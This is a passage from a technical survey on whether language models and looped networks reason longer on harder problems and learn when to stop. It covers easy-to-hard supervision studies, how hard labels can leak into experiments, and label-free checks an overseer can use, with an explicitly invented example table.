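Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 attempts at each setting. To keep each output short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position with each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Total tokens dropped at that size, partly because a run ended at its first mistake. They report that tokens per request, a better measure, also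 fell once the puzzle was too hard for the model.

The models did not always write less when they failed. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards but kept using many tokens, often moving the same disks back and forth. In River Crossing, the model used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it was also least successful. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and used relatively few tokens. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and token use could fall as puzzles grew simply because the larger puzzles were easier.

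The experimenters did not know what the models had trained on, so neither the original experiments nor the replication can show what happens beyond the training range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so were probably rare in training. If that is right, a puzzle with a short solution can be further from a model's training data than one with a long solution.

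### Results from newer models

Later studies have found both failures on large puzzles and steady growth in reasoning length, but on different tasks. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably lead to correct answers.

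*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) used simpler tasks of adjustable size, such as finding the majority symbol in a list. On tasks that, according to theory, require written reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its reasoning grew in proportion to the size of the input. On tasks it could solve without reasoning, such as finding a maximum, the length did not grow. A good stopping rule should produce this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority problems with 101 items, but its accuracy fell to about 75% on the larger problems.

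*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning also grew linearly with plan complexity in block-stacking problems. These results show that reasoning length in newer models can closely follow difficulty while the models succeed. GPT-5.2 did not fail at any size tested, so its results don't show whether its reasoning would become shorter at sizes where it fails.

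Reasoning length also depends on an effort setting the user chooses. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a higher setting never reduced a model's average number of reasoning tokens. At the setting where each model used the most reasoning tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 per trial and GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611. A test of whether reasoning gets longer on harder inputs therefore has to keep the setting fixed, and raw token counts from different models are hard to compare.

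### Search traces with a known training range

Palod and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by training a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch. It had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, it had to write out the steps of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The length of the true A* trace measures exactly how much search each maze requires. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) had presumed that a model trained on such traces would write more tokens whenever A* needed more search.

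Wilson's algorithm generated all 500,000 training mazes. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and the length of its traces visibly correlated with the length of the true traces. The correlation was much weaker on mazes generated by other methods, and it disappeared on two kinds, the "drunkard's walk" caves and the randomly placed walls used in an earlier project called Searchformer.

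The model did worst on grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, which a person would find trivial. It solved 5 out of 100. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid path. In this case, a long trace indicated that the problem was unfamiliar rather than hard.

The structure of the mazes may explain the result. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes without loops, so only one route leads to each cell. In the caves, among the random walls and on the open grid, a search can reach the same cell by several routes, so it has to keep track of the cells it has already recorded. Training never required the model to do this across separate routes. A model that loses track could keep searching indefinitely, which would explain the runs that reached the limit. Palod and colleagues themselves attribute the result more generally to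 distance from the training data.

The test mazes were unfamiliar but no larger, so the experiment does not isolate what happens when a familiar kind of maze needs a longer search than any in training. It also tested only one model, and the evidence on trace length is scatter plots with no measured correlation. Palod and colleagues extend their conclusion to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, but this is uncertain because the training differed. Their model learned to copy every token of a trace, including where it ends, while R1's later training rewarded right answers and did not constrain the length of the reasoning.

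## Whether labels on easy problems can teach a model when to stop on hard ones

Rewarding right answers requires someone to know which answers are right. On specialised physics questions, even people with doctorates or studying for them can be wrong as much as 40% of the time, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). One response is easy-to-hard supervision, in which developers train a model on easy problems with reliable labels and hope that it will also solve hard ones. If this works, people could oversee models on problems too difficult for them to label.

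A network with learned halting must learn from the labels on easy problems both how to work out an answer and how long to keep computing.

### What training on easy problems has achieved

Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on hard questions in three conditions: after training on easy questions (E), after training on hard ones (H), and with no training examples (U). Their main score is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training provides:

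(E − U) / (H − U).

Hase and colleagues used school science, high-school and college science, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and school mathematics. With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B scored between 70% and 100% on this measure. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the score was 74% with examples from eighth grade and 57% with examples from third grade. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and do not claim that the examples teach new skills.

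Most of this evidence has little to do with halting. On the science questions, the experimenters compared the model's probabilities for the answer choices, so the model didn't have to decide when to stop. On the mathematics questions, it wrote out its reasoning and did have to stop. Easy problems took 2 or 3 steps and hard ones took 6 to 11. In one published example, the model wrote a correct eight-step solution after seeing only solutions to easy problems in its prompt, but its pretraining text may well have included solutions of that length. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it, mathematics was the only subject where training on easy problems seemed to carry over less well to hard ones.

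Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed that the ability to judge solutions carries over to hard problems better than the ability to write them. They used competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 in difficulty. Training included solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model on the easy levels to score solutions, then used it either to choose among many sampled solutions or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

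The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on levels 4 and 5. The two columns are for two sets of example solutions.

| Training | Hard questions right, PRM800K solutions (%) | Hard questions right, MetaMath solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy questions, rewarding right answers | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Or on all questions, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 14.9 | 16.0 |
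| Or on all questions, rewarding right answers to hard ones too | 10.7 | 13.4 |

The models trained without hard answers did better than those trained with them, although the runs in the last row also lacked the reward model. The gains on hard questions were small. The test set had roughly 270 of them, so a rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is about seven more correct answers. With a different training method, adding the unlabelled hard questions lowered accuracy on hard questions from 16.0% to 10.7%. The reward model scored only finished solutions, so the experiment did not test whether it could signal when a model should stop.

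Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by how often thousands of language models had failed them, and trained seven models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less on groups further away, where models sometimes did worse than before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems at difficulty levels 4 and 5 worked better than training on levels 1 to 3 at every test difficulty, whereas Sun and colleagues had found hard-only training worse than easy-only training.

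Newer work still shows some transfer from easy to hard problems. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on problems with small graphs improved results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on only very easy or only very hard questions generally did worse than training on a mixture, though its training signal came from a teacher model instead of labels.

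### The argument for concern

These studies measured answers. The concern about stopping rests mainly on an argument with four premises:

1. People can reliably label only the easy problems.
2. The hard problems need more steps.
3. Only the loss on easy problems trains the stopping rule.
4. Stopping rules that agree on all the easy problems can differ on hard ones.

If all four are true, the easy labels alone do not determine when the model stops on a hard problem. The model might still stop at a good step, so we can't conclude that it will stop too early.

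Developers don't need labels for hard problems whose answers they can check, such as Sudoku puzzles and formal proofs. They can train the halting unit on these problems, or run the network until its answer passes the check. They still have to decide when to give up on a problem that the network never solves. A check may also cover only part of what matters. For example, confirming that a route leads through a maze is easier than confirming that no shorter route exists. For parity, checking an answer takes as much work as finding it.

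Unreliable labels on hard problems could help as well. Suppose 20% of them are wrong at random, and the halting unit learns to predict whether the current answer matches the label, as HRM's does. A right answer would match 80% of the time, and a wrong one would match much less often if there are many possible answers, so the unit could still learn to tell them apart. Systematic errors would be worse, because they would train the network to stop at the labellers' mistakes.

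The link between difficulty and number of steps is also weaker than the second premise suggests. A college question may be hard because it requires an obscure fact, which running longer won't supply. Kordi and colleagues compared the number of steps in a written solution with how hard the question was for language models. The correlation was 0.49 on one set of school mathematics problems and −0.08 on competition mathematics. The premise is safest for tasks such as following a chain of relations.

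Small networks trained from scratch on easy examples fit the third premise well, but pretrained language models do not. Their pretraining text contains long solutions, and fine-tuning on easy problems might preserve what they learned about when to stop from those solutions. Sun and colleagues' method also lets a model practise on hard questions without labels, but the reward model, trained only on easy questions, must then generalize to hard ones. If it gave high scores to polished but unfinished solutions, the model being trained would learn to stop too early. Confidence and convergence rules need no training, but developers with reliable labels only for easy problems would have to set the thresholds on those problems.

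The three imagined rules for addition show that the fourth premise is true in principle, but not how often training produces such different rules. Kuo and colleagues retrained looped networks, changing only the order of the training data or only the initial weights. Accuracy on longer additions varied between runs at least as much as when they changed both, even among networks with similar accuracy on the training lengths. Easy examples therefore did not determine how these networks computed longer sums. But the experimenters set the number of steps by a rule, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned stopping.

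The strongest objection to the argument is that a halting unit may learn to detect when an answer is finished, and this ability may carry over to longer problems. Stopping signals kept working beyond the training lengths in decimal addition and on sequences of 512 swaps. They also did so in most cases for the classifier that recognised closed brackets.

These results are good reason not to expect premature halting on every hard problem, but they do not show that labels on easy problems guarantee a stopping rule that works on hard ones.

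### How hard labels can influence an experiment

The researchers in these experiments know the answers to the hard problems, which they wouldn't in the situation the experiments are meant to imitate. Even if they train the model only on easy problems, knowing the hard answers can influence their other choices and so affect the result.

| Experiment | How hard answers could have had an influence |
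|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | The test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data. |
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels decided which saved version of a model to use. |
| Ibrahimli and colleagues | They monitored accuracy on longer numbers during training, and used different priors and step limits for each training range. |
| Kuo and colleagues | They compared training settings by accuracy on longer inputs. |
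| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Accuracy on larger problems showed how many extra steps were useful. |

The clearest case is the work of Sun and colleagues, who used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training in all their reinforcement learning runs. Choosing among a few versions of a model reveals little about the answers to the hard questions, but the gains on those questions were also small.

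In the decimal-addition experiments, Ibrahimli and colleagues tracked accuracy on the ten lengths just above each training range. They used the final version of each network for their main results, so they did not pick the version that did best on longer numbers. To be cautious, one can count the monitored lengths as part of the easy range:

| Digits in training | Longest monitored length | Longest numbers with over 99% of sums right | Extrapolation beyond the monitored lengths |
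|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20 digits | 13 digits | none |
| 1 to 20 | 30 digits | 34 digits | 1.1 times |
| 1 to 40 | 50 digits | 72 digits | 1.4 times |

Only the last network then extrapolates far. Results for longer numbers could still have influenced the choice of priors, step limits and the halting threshold of 0.2, though nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

For their learned method, Kuo and colleagues tested three values of the bonus for spreading out probability and used the one that scored best on longer additions. But they kept a training limit of 20 steps even though a limit of 10 had scored higher, so they evidently did not tune every setting this way. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose their training settings so that training would converge. Neither that choice nor their rule of answering from the most confident step requires labels on hard problems, but choosing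 the number of steps from a graph of accuracy on hard problems does.

A strict test would allow researchers to use the hard answers only once, to calculate the final score. Before that, they would have to fix the following without looking at accuracy on hard problems:

- the network's design, training loss and prior;
- the stopping rule, its threshold and the step limit at test time;
- the amount of training and the version of the network to test.

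Researchers could hold back the hardest of the easy problems and use them to choose settings. For example, they could train on numbers of 1 to 10 digits, choose settings on 11 to 20 digits, and run the final test on 21 to 40 digits. They would also have to report every training run, because dropping the runs that do badly on hard problems also uses labels from the hard problems. For a pretrained model, the test problems would have to be private or newer than its training data.

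Even a strict test needs hard problems with known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore not apply to problems nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

### What an overseer can measure without hard labels

An overseer who does not know the answers can still plot the number of steps the network takes before halting against an estimate of each problem's difficulty. If the number of steps rises with difficulty on easy problems but levels off on harder ones, near the length of the longest training runs, the network may be stopping too early. The difficulty estimate has to come from the question itself, such as its number of digits or relations, because the overseer has no solution in which to count steps.

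The difficulty scores of Kordi and colleagues would not be suitable. They come from a model used in educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the language model and β is the difficulty of the question. Estimating β requires marked answers, and so hard labels.

A second measurement is the share of runs that reach the step limit. The code ended those runs, so their final step is little evidence of when the halting unit would have stopped.

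The overseer can also make the network continue past its chosen step and count how many answers change. Correcting an answer changes it, so this count is an upper limit on how many runs stopped too early and were corrected by the extra steps. If 20 more steps change 3% of answers, at most 3% of runs stopped too early in this sense. The true figure could be zero, because the changes may not be corrections.

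Kuo and colleagues measured a related quantity, the flip rate, on binary addition. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose answer changes from one step to the next. Summing the flip rates over the extra steps gives a looser upper limit.

### An invented example

The following networks and numbers are invented. Six networks have learned to follow a chain of links to its last item, using labelled chains of up to 20 links. An overseer gives each network 100 chains of 40 links, with a limit of 80 steps, then makes it continue for 20 steps after it stops. The overseer cannot see the last column.

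| Network | Average steps on 20 links | Average steps on 40 links | Runs that reach the limit | Answers that change | Right answers when the network stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 98 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 0 | 90 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 97 |
| E | 20 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 | 55 |

The checks reveal a problem with network C, which takes hardly any more steps on the longer chains and changes most of its answers when it continues. They also show that F never stops by itself on these chains, but they don't detect that nearly half of its answers are wrong.

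The overseer cannot tell networks D and E apart by running them for 20 extra steps after they stop. D follows two links per step, so it finishes a chain of 40 links by step 20 and is right to stop at about step 22. E follows one link at a time and outputs the same provisional answer until about step 50, but the extra steps end at about step 42. With 40 extra steps, the overseer would see only E's answers change.

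Networks A and B also look identical, but running them longer would not help. B fails to track its position in long chains and settles on a wrong item, after which its answer does not change. Its step count grows correctly and its halting unit stops at a sensible point, so the failure is in the computation.

Training a second network from different initial weights might reveal B's errors. Wherever two networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a fraction d of the problems, their average error rate is at least d/2. For example, if they disagreed on 80 of the 100 chains, their average error rate would be at least 40%.

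Comparing the outputs of different runs could help in cases like Kuo and colleagues' Copy task, where the networks with learned stopping had consistently low accuracy on longer inputs. If the runs made different mistakes, the comparison would reveal many of the errors without labels. But if every run left out the same part of a long input, their outputs would match, and an overseer would see no sign of the error.
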